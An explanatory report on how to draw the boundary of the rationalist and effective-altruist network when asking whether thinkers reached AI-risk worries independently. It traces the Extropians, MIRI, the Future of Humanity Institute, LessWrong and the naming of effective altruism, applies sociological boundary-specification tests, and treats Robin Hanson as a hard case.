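# Where the rationalist and effective-altruist network begins and ends in the history of AI risk

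## What is the rationalist and effective-altruist network, and why does its edge matter?

The rationalist and effective-altruist network consists of people and organisations tied to the rationalist movement, the effective-altruist movement, or both. The rationalist community grew from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason better and correct for their own biases. People in effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Many of those who warn about AI risk come from one movement or the other. AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, with human extinction as the worst case.

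Histories of AI risk often say that certain thinkers came to the same fear independently of this network. Whether a given person did depends on who counts as part of the network, and from what date. In this report, the network's edge is the line between people inside and outside it at a stated date. People can agree on every fact about someone's life and still disagree about whether that person was independent, because they draw the edge in different places.

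### The movements and the institute at the centre

The oldest movement in this history is transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to organise the movement, describes the enthusiasts of the 1970s and 1980s for life extension, space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as separate groups with no common worldview. In Bostrom's account, Max More and Tom Morrow began to bring them together in 1988 with a magazine, Extropy. The circle around More's magazine, institute and email list became known as the Extropians. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, by the sociologist James Hughes, published by the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the same date for the first issue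 and dates the email list to 1991. In early 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce, a utilitarian thinker, founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they wanted to be open to people of all political views and more respectable in universities.

Transhumanists discussed machines far more intelligent than people as a promise and sometimes as a threat. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for a threat that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked superintelligent machines high on his list of such threats.

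The rationalist community came later. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky moved to the new site LessWrong in 2009. *History of Less Wrong* describes how he had been working on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills that such research needs, hoping to train people who could do it. Worry about AI therefore came before the rationalist half of the network and was one of the reasons for starting it.

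Effective altruism, by contrast, began with charitable giving. Its first organisations include Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a significant part of their income to cost-effective charities. By the society's account, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord was inspired by ethicists such as Peter Singer and launched it with his colleague Will MacAskill in November 2009. Ord has traced his interest to an essay he wrote on global poverty. Within a year the society had 64 members. None of this early activity concerned AI, which makes it harder to treat the two movements as a single source of alarm.

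One body stands at or near the centre of every account of the network: the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that since 2013 has gone by the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI dates its founding to 2000 and names Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins as the founders. They did not set out to warn anyone. They wanted to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and it was some time between 2000 and 2003 that Yudkowsky realised there would be a problem in aligning such a machine with human values. The institute then turned most of its research to that problem. (Its position today is about as far from the first one as it could be: MIRI holds that extinction is the default outcome and that AI development should stop.)

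The institute's tax filings slightly complicate this story of conversion. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, quotes the purpose the institute declared for 2000 to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" suggests that the founders gave some thought to the machine's conduct early on. But planning to build such a machine is very different from warning against it, and the network's worry about AI probably began a year or more after the institute was founded.

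Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, to study big-picture questions about human civilisation. Sandberg (2024), one of its long-serving researchers, gives 2005 as the founding year and three years as the initial term in a final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. The Oxford Martin School, the institute's first funder, gives the same year on its page *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

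### Eight dates and three edges

People who argue about the network often draw its edge in one of three places. The narrow edge includes only people tied to the rationalist blogs or to effective altruism and its first organisations. The middle edge adds the Singularity Institute, Bostrom's early papers on AI and extinction, and the Future of Humanity Institute. The wide edge adds the Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association. Someone who prefers a narrower edge can still call the excluded groups ancestors, meaning that the network later drew people or ideas from them but they were not part of it.

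| Date | Event | Inside on which edge | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of Extropy | Wide only | *A History of Transhumanist Thought*; IEET |
| Early 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association | Wide only | *A History of Transhumanist Thought* |
| 27 July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute | Middle and wide | *Timeline of AI safety*; MIRI (year only) |
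| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute | Middle and wide | Sandberg; Oxford Martin School |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins | All three | Sandberg; *History of Less Wrong* |
| February to March 2009 | Yudkowsky starts LessWrong | All three | *History of Less Wrong* (February) |
| November 2009 | Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can | All three | Giving What We Can |
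| December 2011 | Organisers in Oxford choose the name "effective altruism" | All three | See below |

Sources date the start of LessWrong to either February or March 2009 because a test version went up in February, with posting closed to ordinary users, and Yudkowsky announced on 5 March that posting was open, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. Giving What We Can (2019) celebrated its tenth anniversary on 14 November, which dates its launch to 14 November 2009, and reported that it started with 23 members. MacAskill's paper *The Definition of Effective Altruism* traces the name "effective altruism" to a vote on 3 December 2011 among seventeen people who were setting up an umbrella organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Records of that vote differ by two days, but the difference does not affect any argument about the network's edge.

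Of the eight items in the table, Bostrom founded two and Yudkowsky was involved in three. This overlap in people is the main reason anyone places the network's edge before 2006. But more than two decades separate the first row from the last, and most of the people who voted on a charity's name in 2011 had no part in a Californian magazine of 1988.

### Two rival claims

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan bluntly makes one of the two claims about the network, that the loudest voices warning of the end of the world come from "a very specific twenty-five-year-old internet subculture". He describes overlapping friendships, love affairs and funding relationships that run through the AI companies, the safety institutes and the philanthropies. If concern about AI comes from a single social circle, the number of people who voice it proves little. Suppose one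 writer persuaded ninety-nine others. The total of a hundred worried people then reflects how persuasive the writer was and how much the ninety-nine checked for themselves, and people who share friends and employers may not check very hard.

Money can strengthen the effect, since a researcher who is worried about AI finds a job in the network more easily than a sceptic does. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective-altruist movement's forum, reports that by July 2022 the institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and over $670,000 from funds named after the movement. This can happen without bad faith, and it does not show that the worry is mistaken, but it does mean that the number of people who share the worry cannot be used as evidence for it.

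The rival claim is that people with no tie to the network came to the same worry, and that this makes the worry more credible. Some of these people indisputably had no tie, because they wrote before any part of the network existed. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about the moral and technical consequences of automation. In 2016 the AI researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell credited him with clearly stating the problem that a machine more intelligent than the people who set its goals may act in ways they can neither predict nor undo. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

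A defender of the single-circle claim could fairly answer these two cases by noting that Bostrom quotes Good in his history of transhumanism. If later members of the network took the idea from Good, then he and the network count as one source, however early he was. A contemporary who had read neither Good nor the network would be stronger evidence. Richard Posner, an American legal scholar who discussed the dangers of advanced AI in a 2004 book, may be one. MIRI wrote in a 2013 blog post that his analysis "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". MIRI was not neutral, since outside confirmation suited it. But it also noted a difference in content, which is better evidence than its verdict. Posner feared machines that would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species, which was not the scenario that worried Bostrom and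 Yudkowsky.

Both sides accept that a belief counts for more when two people reach it separately than when one passes it to the other, though how much more is harder to say and depends on the kind of independence. They disagree about who got the worry about advanced AI from whom, and about where the network's edge lies. A narrow edge leaves more people outside the network, so more count as having come to the worry independently of it, whereas a wide edge counts many of the same people as members or pupils of members.

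Widening the network's edge can weaken the single-circle claim as well as help it, because the more scattered members the network includes, the less it looks like a circle of friends who talked one another into something. By Bostrom's count, the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by the middle of the 2000s. According to IEET's account, most Extropians never met another Extropian in person.

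### A warning from April 2000

Bill Joy's case shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when the magazine *Wired* published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) put humanity in danger of extinction, mainly because their products could copy themselves. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and he urged people to give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

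Joy is plainly independent of the network if we use the narrow edge, since his article appeared six years before Overcoming Bias and nine years before Giving What We Can. He is also independent if we use the middle edge, though this is slightly less certain. The Singularity Institute was founded three months after the article, and its founders wanted at the time to hasten the machines that Joy feared. Bostrom had already written about superintelligence by 1998, but Joy credits other people in his account of how he became worried.

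Those other people make the network's edge hard to place. Joy dates his unease to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was arguing that humans would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. The passage that disturbed Joy most described people letting machines make one decision after another, because the machines decide better, until people depend on them too much to switch them off. Joy then read the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans facing superior robots with the marsupials of South America, nearly all of which died out after a land bridge let northern mammals in. Joy had known some of this circle for years. In October 1989 he spoke at the first nanotechnology conference of the Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had co-founded.

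Bostrom's history includes Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler in the development of transhumanist thought. Yudkowsky moved in the same circles. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that his early writing went out to the Extropians' mailing list, and that in May 2000 he rushed out a paper in time for a Foresight gathering. A historian who draws the network's edge widely enough to include authors whom transhumanists treated as their own will therefore conclude that Joy got his worry from the network. A stricter historian would ask for evidence that Kurzweil or Moravec had ties to the Extropians or the World Transhumanist Association, and Joy's article contains none. Kurzweil's passage about slow surrender was itself a quotation from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who falls outside the network wherever its edge is drawn.

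### The question in 2026

Interest in the network's membership rose sharply after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public note on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years training large models, first at OpenAI and then at its competitor Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Duncan reports that the note drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours and put the chance of this happening within ten years above one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

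In an essay that appeared eight days after the resignation, Duncan argued that the public cannot judge such a warning without knowing who is giving it. He treats membership of the circle as a reason to examine the alarm more sceptically. In November, Williams (2026) objected in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams thinks the movement's ties make it unfit to act on the alarm and wants humanists to take the lead instead. Both arguments need a line between insiders and everyone else, and whether Coxon's jobs make him an insider depends on what sort of tie counts.

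Duncan's figures imply roughly where he draws the line. A subculture that was twenty-five years old in 2026 began around 2001, about five years before Overcoming Bias and just after the Singularity Institute was founded. That is close to the middle edge, which places Bill Joy's warning outside the network.

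## How can one decide who is inside a network?

In sociology, a network is a set of people or organisations and the ties of some stated kind between them. Before researchers can describe a network, they have to choose which people and ties to include, and the choice affects everything they find afterwards. Sociologists call this the boundary specification problem, and their discussions of it go back to a 1983 chapter by Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky. According to Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis*, the chapter's main lesson is that the validity of the data depends on whether the boundary matches the social system or mechanism the researcher wants to study.

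Deciding who is inside a network is hard partly because people treat networks as groups. Borgatti and Halgin (2011), in *On Network Theory*, point out that a group has insiders and outsiders, even when its boundary is fuzzy. Someone who studies gangs in Los Angeles cannot count every young man in the area as a gang member. A network has no natural boundary, because the researcher creates it by choosing a set of people and a type of tie. The rationalist and effective-altruist network has features of both a group and a network. The two movements have names, and people can say whether they belong. But friendships, jobs and grants connect the movements to people who would never say they belong, and it isn't obvious where a historian should stop following these ties.

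### Realist and nominalist edges

One solution is to let the members define the boundary. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2008) describes this realist approach, in which the network contains whoever its members recognise as belonging, much as students know who is a student. In the nominalist approach, the researcher sets the boundary by a formal rule that suits the study, such as including only the top 500 business firms, and the people on either side may be unaware of it.

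Members can disagree about who belongs, as Extropians did in 1997. A researcher's rule for who counts as a member can also exclude important ties. When sociologists mapped romances at a large high school over eighteen months, more than half were with people who did not attend the school. Laumann and his co-authors wanted researchers to check, rather than assume, that their rule matches the members' own sense of the boundary.

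Borgatti and Halgin, who side with the nominalists, put the distinction in terms of ties. A realist in their sense thinks there is one true network to discover. A nominalist thinks that asking "Who are your friends?" and "Whose advice do you seek?" produces two different networks, and that the purpose of the research determines which to use.

A historian of AI risk wants to know whether the worry passed from one person to another. That favours a nominalist boundary, drawn around ties through which an idea can spread, such as a shared mailing list or a collaboration. A realist boundary would show who felt part of a movement, but a reader could pick up the worry from Yudkowsky's posts without feeling part of one. A historian who already wants to call certain thinkers independent may choose a rule that leaves them outside, so it helps to fix the rule before looking at the names.

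### Why omissions change the picture

In a small example from Kossinets, seven people have eleven ties among them, an average of just over three each. If a researcher leaves out one well-connected person, four ties disappear from the data too. The remaining six people then appear to average two and a third ties each, about a quarter fewer, although their real ties have not changed.

Leaving out a meeting place can do more damage. Suppose the seven people, A to G, meet in three groups: A, B and C in one, C, D and E in another, and D, E, F and G in the last. If no record survives of the group that contained C, D and E, the network splits into two unconnected pieces. A historian who found the same idea in both pieces would conclude that it had arisen twice. Ignoring a mailing list could cause the same error in a history of AI risk.

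To measure such errors in a real network, Kossinets took a database of 16,726 physicists and the 22,016 papers they wrote between 1995 and 1999, treated it as complete, and deleted parts of it at random. With more than about 8% of the authors missing, the largest connected cluster came out over a tenth too small. Deleting papers had a stranger effect, which was to make the network look more tightly knit than it was. Each paper ties all its authors to one another, so the surviving papers still formed complete little cliques, while many of the links between cliques had gone. A critic who knows the AI-risk network from a few lists and parties may overrate how closed it is for the same reason. (Historians do not lose their evidence at random, however, so the physicists are only a rough guide.)

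The opposite mistake is to see influence where there was none. *Network Inference in Public Administration* (2024) warns that a shared context can affect both whether two people form a tie and what they think. For example, two students might each read I. J. Good's 1965 article on machines that design better machines, start to worry, and meet years later on a mailing list for people with that worry. They would have a tie and a belief in common, but neither would have got the belief from the other. A historian who overlooks Good's article will probably credit the mailing list for their belief.

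### Six tests of membership

*Social Network Analysis* (Marin and Wellman 2009) describes three usual ways to draw a network's boundary, using the example of medical researchers studying heart disease. The first is to count the people employed in hospital cardiology departments. The second is to count those who attended at least two cardiology conferences in three years. The third is to start with people who published in a key journal and add their co-authors, then the co-authors of those co-authors, and so on. In a history of AI risk, these become tests of where people worked, what they took part in, and whether a chain of connections links them to known members. Three more tests are who funded them, whether they describe themselves as members, and what they believe.

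| Test | Record that would satisfy it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Calling oneself a member | A dated statement in the person's own words | Misses people who dislike labels |
| Holding a post | A staff list, contract, board minute or tax filing | Counts employees who just wanted a job, and misses volunteers |
| Taking part in the same lists and meetings | Archived messages, bylines or attendance lists over a sustained period | Counts critics and the curious, since subscribing to a list does not make one a believer |
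| Sharing money | Accounts that name the giver, the recipient and the year | Takes payment for work as a sign of agreement |
| Sharing beliefs | A dated text in which the person argues for the belief | Counts strangers who reached the same view alone |
| Descent | A letter, memoir or acknowledgement that names the member who taught or recruited the person | Takes acquaintance for teaching |

Self-description is a weak test of who is a rationalist, as rationalists half-jokingly admit. The blogger Aspden (2021) writes, "Like most rationalists, I do not identify as a rationalist," and adds that the movement now includes people who do use the label but do not remember where it came from. If Aspden is right, the test is more likely to include newcomers than the people who were there at the start, which is a problem for a history of origins.

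Participation is a proxy for social ties. Borgatti and Halgin note that researchers often use shared membership of a club or board in this way when they cannot observe the ties themselves. The ties may have formed when people met at the club, or existing friends may have joined together. Participation is also a matter of degree. Marin and Wellman make this point about university departments, where full-time, visiting and retired professors all belong, but not equally. Someone who posted to a mailing list every week for ten years had far more chance to absorb its members' worries than someone who posted twice.

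Belief has a particular problem as a test of membership when the aim is to judge whether people came to worry about AI independently. If the worry alone makes someone a member, then by definition nobody outside the network can have it. A shared belief is also only a similarity between people, and Marin and Wellman observe that network analysts seldom count any similarity except shared group membership as a tie. Belief can therefore support a case for membership but should not decide it alone.

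Intellectual descent comes closest to what the historian wants to know, but it is the hardest test to document. People forget where they first met an idea, or they met it in several places, and few describe their sources as fully as Bill Joy did in *Wired*. The test also needs a starting point. Without one, it leads back from Bostrom to Good, then to whoever influenced Good, and soon everyone counts as inside the network.

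### Members, ancestors and hosts

The tests can show that a person or organisation was connected to the network, but there are several kinds of connection.

A member at a given date has continuing dealings with other members, so ideas can pass in both directions. An ancestor is an earlier group whose ideas passed to the later network, but not the other way round. A host employs, houses or funds members but has purposes of its own, which it would still pursue if the members left. George Mason University in Virginia is a host. It employs Robin Hanson, who helped to start Overcoming Bias, but it would still be a university without him, and his colleagues in the economics department are not members just because they work alongside him.

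People often conflate the first two. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, makes a claim about ancestry when he writes that the Extropians influence much of today's online intellectual culture, especially in effective altruism and rationalism. He also names Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson as prominent Extropians, and someone would cite this overlap of people to argue that the Extropians were an early part of the network itself.

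Membership also needs a date, because a person can be outside the network in 1998 and inside it in 2008. Organisations change too. According to Overcoming Bias' *About*, the site started as a group blog with a few dozen authors, though Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. It became Hanson's personal blog after Yudkowsky left for LessWrong, took on three new co-bloggers in 2012, and was a personal blog again in 2013. Someone who wrote for it in 2008 was helping to found a movement, but it would be hard to say that of someone who left a comment in 2014.

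Whether a thinker came to worry about AI independently depends on whether the worry began before he or she joined the network. Someone who joined in 2008 but had worried since 1998 came to the worry independently, however central he or she later became. If the worry began in 2010, it probably was not independent. Borgatti and Halgin suggest a suitable method, using the example of new students at a university. The researcher lists the whole class on the first day, when perhaps none of them are friends, and then watches the friendships form. A historian can likewise list everyone who wrote about dangerous AI, whether or not they knew one another, and then date each tie.

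### A hard case: Robin Hanson

Hanson was an AI researcher before earning a doctorate in social science and becoming an economist. He has spent decades among people who worry about AI while disputing the argument that worries many of them most.

On his personal page, Hanson calls himself "not a joiner" and says that he has taken part in the Extropians' mailing list since 1991 but does not sign onto "Extropianism" or any other "ism". The page gives his age as 48, which places its last update in 2007 or 2008, though some passages are plainly from about 1999. In a later post, *Don't Be "Rationalist"*, he advised his readers against calling themselves rationalists. He had published it by June 2014, when the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex replied in *Constant Vigilance* (2014). Hanson's reason was that people have a limited amount of honesty and should use it on a few topics, so the post is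 weaker evidence of his distance from the movement than its title suggests. He sounds more detached in *My Hopes For Rationality*, where he places his blog "near the center of the origin" of the rationalist movement and then complains that "they" came to trust their leaders too much.

Other people have been readier to include Hanson. Aspden, who writes the movement's history as an insider, begins with the blog Hanson shared with Yudkowsky and calls their work a joint project. A realist boundary therefore gives two answers, depending on whether the historian relies on Hanson's account or on those of the people around him.

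Judging people by the posts they have held also gives unclear results. Hanson has spent his career at George Mason, which is at most a host for the network. He helped to run Overcoming Bias, but that was hardly a post, since none of the blog's supporting organisations paid its writers to blog, according to its *About* page. He was also once a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, which counts if the institute was inside the network at the time.

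Hanson clearly took part in the network. Besides participating in the Extropians' list and the blog, he debated Yudkowsky at length in late 2008 over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". The two met again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to the LessWrong entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky's institute then published both sides as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. The effective-altruist forum's entry *Robin Hanson* lists interviews with him by that institute in 2013, the funder Open Philanthropy in 2014, the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2018 and the research group AI Impacts in 2019.

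Hanson also passes the money test, but only from 2016. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* records $277,435 for him to study a future in which AI grows out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software and no single group controls it. The funder said it did not believe these scenarios were necessarily the most likely, so the grant is not evidence that it and Hanson agreed. Hanson had planned the project before the funder showed interest, but would have turned to other research without the grant.

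Hanson fails the test of belief, at least if the belief is that AI is an urgent danger. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) explains the scenario that Hanson disputes, in which an AI that is better than people at building AIs builds a smarter one, which builds a smarter one still, until within weeks or even hours one of them can take over the world. Hanson has replied that this would take a very uneven leap in technology that improves abilities across the board and stays secret inside one project for a long time, and that each of these is rare and all three together are rarer. Open Philanthropy (2016) spoke with him about his reasons for doubt as part of its investigation into AI risk, including how complex systems typically improve and how much advantage innovations tend to give. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reported his view that it was the wrong time to put a lot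 of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late. He passes easily if we define the shared belief more loosely, as the view that advanced AI could transform the world and deserves serious study.

He did not come out of the rationalist community either. He had been on the Extropians' list for fifteen years when Overcoming Bias began, and he wrote for the blog as a founder. If anything, he influenced the rationalists. It is harder to tell whether the Extropians influenced his thinking about AI, because he had professional experience of the subject and his page does not say what he learned from the list.

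Hanson is therefore inside the network by participation and money, outside it by self-description, belief and descent, and uncertain by post. He counts as a member if passing one test is enough, but not if all six are required. For tracing how ideas spread, participation should probably weigh most, which would put him inside. Including him matters for the claim that AI worry comes from a single circle whose members talked one another into it, because one of the circle's founding figures would then have heard the argument for years from its best-known advocate without being persuaded.

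### Which tests lead to which edge

The narrow boundary is based on self-description, jobs in organisations that belong to one of the two movements, and participation in the rationalist blogs. These tests cannot be applied to the period before the first of those blogs. Members would recognise this boundary most readily, so it is the most realist of the three.

A historian can draw the middle boundary by adding shared belief as a criterion and tracing leading members' careers back to the organisations they ran before the movements existed. This boundary includes Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Tests based on positions held or meetings attended don't apply to Bostrom's early papers, so the case for including them rests on their arguments and on who learned from them.

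The case for drawing the network's boundary widely rests on shared participants and descent. Hanson and Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' mailing list years before they shared a blog, and Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association before he founded his institute. A historian can accept all these records and still call both groups ancestors rather than members, because they received little from the later network. Further archival work may not settle whether descent is enough for membership.

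The choice also changes when a person enters the network. If participation is enough, Hanson has been inside since 1991 on the wide edge and since November 2006 on the narrow edge. On the middle edge, the date is also November 2006, unless his association with the Future of Humanity Institute began earlier. If self-description is required, he has never been inside.

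## When did the rationalist and effective-altruist movements begin?

A short argument from dates would settle all four disputed cases without anyone having to ask who knew whom:

1. Effective altruism did not exist before about 2011.
2. Nothing can belong to a movement that does not yet exist.
3. The Extropians, the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom's early papers and the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute all came before 2011.
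4. All four were therefore outside the network.

The effective-altruist movement may be older than its name, which dates from 2011. The argument's conclusion also covers a network that includes the rationalists, though the first three steps are not about them. The argument is still attractive because anyone can check its dates.

### How a vote in Oxford produced the name

In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched High Impact Careers, which advised people on doing good through their work and soon became 80,000 Hours. That summer they and others wanted to register it and Giving What We Can as a single charity so that they could employ staff, and the charity needed a name.

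The people involved also needed a name. In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) found from old emails that the usual term had been the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". The group tried combining words such as "effective", "rational" and "optimal" with words such as "altruism" and "charity", and drew up a shortlist of fifteen names. The rejected names included the Big Visions Network and the Effective Utilitarian Community. The Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin, though nobody felt strongly about it. MacAskill had argued for the winning phrase but did not expect the public to hear it. The centre was meant only as a legal entity, and he thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on.

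For the next year, "effective altruism" was one label among many. Kaufman (2012), in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed eight names that people were using in March 2012, including "Smart Giving" and "Optimal Philanthropy", and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he had added that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

Others had paired the words "effective" and "altruist" or "altruism" before the Oxford vote. Commenters on MacAskill's history found that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, and that a contributor called Anand had started a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003 on the wiki of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list about the future of intelligence. Yudkowsky declined credit for coining the term. He replied that there are only so many things one can call the idea, so it isn't surprising that people hit on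 the same phrase twice.

### What existed before the name

The charitable side of effective altruism had its own organisations well before the vote. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at hedge funds, founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good with a donation. Giving What We Can followed in 2009, and its members pledged $21 million in the first year, according to *History of effective altruism*.

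*Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis, 2022) describes Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians that opened in 2008 and whose users included Ord and MacAskill. In January 2010, a year before High Impact Careers, Anthis was at high school and asked the forum which careers would do the most good. Other users suggested earning money to give away, working directly for a cause, or recruiting more people.

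Anthis concludes that effective altruism formed between 2008 and 2012, as at least four overlapping groups came together: the Singularity Institute with LessWrong, GiveWell with the foundation Good Ventures, Felicifia, and the Oxford organisations. In *When Did EA Start?*, Kaufman (2023) gives nearly the same dates, with no movement at the start of 2008 and a complete one by 2012. An academic paper, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), describes the movement as a little over fifteen years old, which puts its start at about 2009.

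The argument's date of 2011 is therefore two or three years too late. But correcting it doesn't affect the four disputed cases, because even the most recent, the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute, came three years before 2008.

Any case for an earlier start has to rest on the movements' ideas, which are older than their organisations. Peter Singer published his essay on the duty to relieve famine in 1972, and Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003 that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority. The most striking early texts, however, are requests for money.

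### The donor appeals of 2002

In the autumn of 2002 the Singularity Institute rebuilt its website. Yudkowsky announced the new pages to the Extropians' mailing list in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. One page explained why small donations matter. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a working paper on the movement's transhumanist roots, quotes the page's central question: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" The institute answered no, calling the Singularity, meaning the creation of intelligence greater than human, the most effective way it knew to turn a given sum into the most good for the most people. On another page it recommended work on smarter-than-human AI as a direct way to solve cancer, AIDS, world hunger and poverty.

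Gleiberman reasonably treats these pages as an early case of what people later called optimal philanthropy. The institute asked donors to compare unrelated problems by the good each dollar would do, which is also how effective altruists choose between causes. Most charities simply ask donors to care about a problem.

Anand's 2003 wiki page comes even closer. He imagined someone giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation, and praised the gift. But he argued that if the donor learned of a way to help humanity more, and for longer, it would be better to use the money that way, even if it was less emotionally satisfying. Apart from his example of a better cause, which was work on the Singularity, the passage could come from a Giving What We Can leaflet.

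A more ordinary explanation for the institute's appeals is that it needed the money. The Singularity Institute's newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) thanked nine donors, three of whom were giving $10 a month, and linked to a page on why even small donations matter.

American tax rules gave the institute another reason to want small gifts. To remain a public charity, an organisation must get at least 10% of its support, and preferably a third, from the public. Each donor's money counts towards this share only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years, so small gifts count in full, but a charity with a single donor has only 2% public support. The institute explained these rules to its supporters and at one point told them it was running short of public support.

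In its appeals, the institute also didn't examine the alternatives, which is necessary to learn whether a small donation would do more good elsewhere. An institute that is asking for money is badly placed to do that. GiveWell, an outsider, later asked roughly the same question about the institute and came to the opposite answer. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill wants the concept to be broad enough to be useful to people with many different moral views, but the 2002 pages allowed for only one cause.

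The appeals are best described as fundraising that used an argument effective altruists later adopted. They are good evidence that the idea was circulating among transhumanists by 2002, and Anand's page is better evidence because he reasoned at some length about a donor's choice. Neither shows that a movement existed. Kaufman knows about the early texts but sets them aside because he wants to know when the ideas began to attract people, and he does not think anyone would have recognised the institute as effective altruist in its first years.

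The quoted passages present advanced AI to donors as the cure for other problems and don't warn them about it. Even a historian who counts the passages as effective altruism could not use them to show that the movement was worried about AI in 2002.

### Can a movement be older than its name?

Nothing can plausibly belong to a movement that does not yet exist, but this causes trouble only when someone confuses the date of the movement's name with the date of the movement. People usually name a group because they already need to talk about it. In 2012, for example, Kaufman wanted to say that he was organising a discussion for "the X movement" but did not know what to put for X. Someone who draws the network's edge widely could argue that if effective altruists went three years without a name, they may have gone ten or twenty.

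This reply sets no obvious limit on who counts as a member. If asking how to do the most good with a sum of money is enough, Singer qualifies from 1972. So do the economists behind Innovations for Poverty Action (2002) and the research centre J-PAL (2003), who wanted evidence about which programmes help the world's poorest people. Their claim is at least as good as that of the Singularity Institute, which was making its appeals in the same years. Taillandier and colleagues note that the search for efficiency in doing good is central to modern philanthropy. Applying the label that loosely would make every predecessor a member, so nobody could have reached the movement's ideas independently of it.

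A better test is whether people regularly talked or worked together on a shared aim. A group can pass it without having a name, and the same test separates members from ancestors. The users of Felicifia met it from 2008. Nothing in the histories by Anthis and Kaufman suggests that the poverty economists and the Singularity Institute's donors did so in 2002. By this test, a historian can call people in 2008 "effective altruists" even if they had never heard the term, but can't extend the label to everyone who had a similar thought before them.

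### The rationalists started earlier

A tie to the rationalists is enough to count as part of the joint network, so an exact starting date for effective altruism would not settle who was inside it. The argument from dates therefore needs a different first premise, that neither movement existed before November 2006, when Overcoming Bias began. All four disputed cases still predate the network under this premise, but the gap between the Future of Humanity Institute and the network shrinks from six years to one.

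The rationalists' unnamed period is also harder to separate from the movement that followed. When Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, he stocked it with his posts from Overcoming Bias, which were later arranged by theme into "sequences" for newcomers to read in order. He found some of the first users on SL4. *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) states that his institute maintained LessWrong and that its salaried staff had written much of the core content.

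The leading writer, some of the readers and the supporting organisation were all in place before the blogs began. The test of continuing dealings, which gives effective altruism a fairly clear start, could take the rationalists back to SL4 or even to the Extropians' list, where Yudkowsky and Hanson both posted. The main subject changed in 2006 with Overcoming Bias, which was about how people reason, whereas the earlier lists were mostly about what technology would bring. The dates alone cannot settle when the rationalists began, because a historian who defines a movement by its aim will choose 2006 and one who defines it by its people will probably choose an earlier date.

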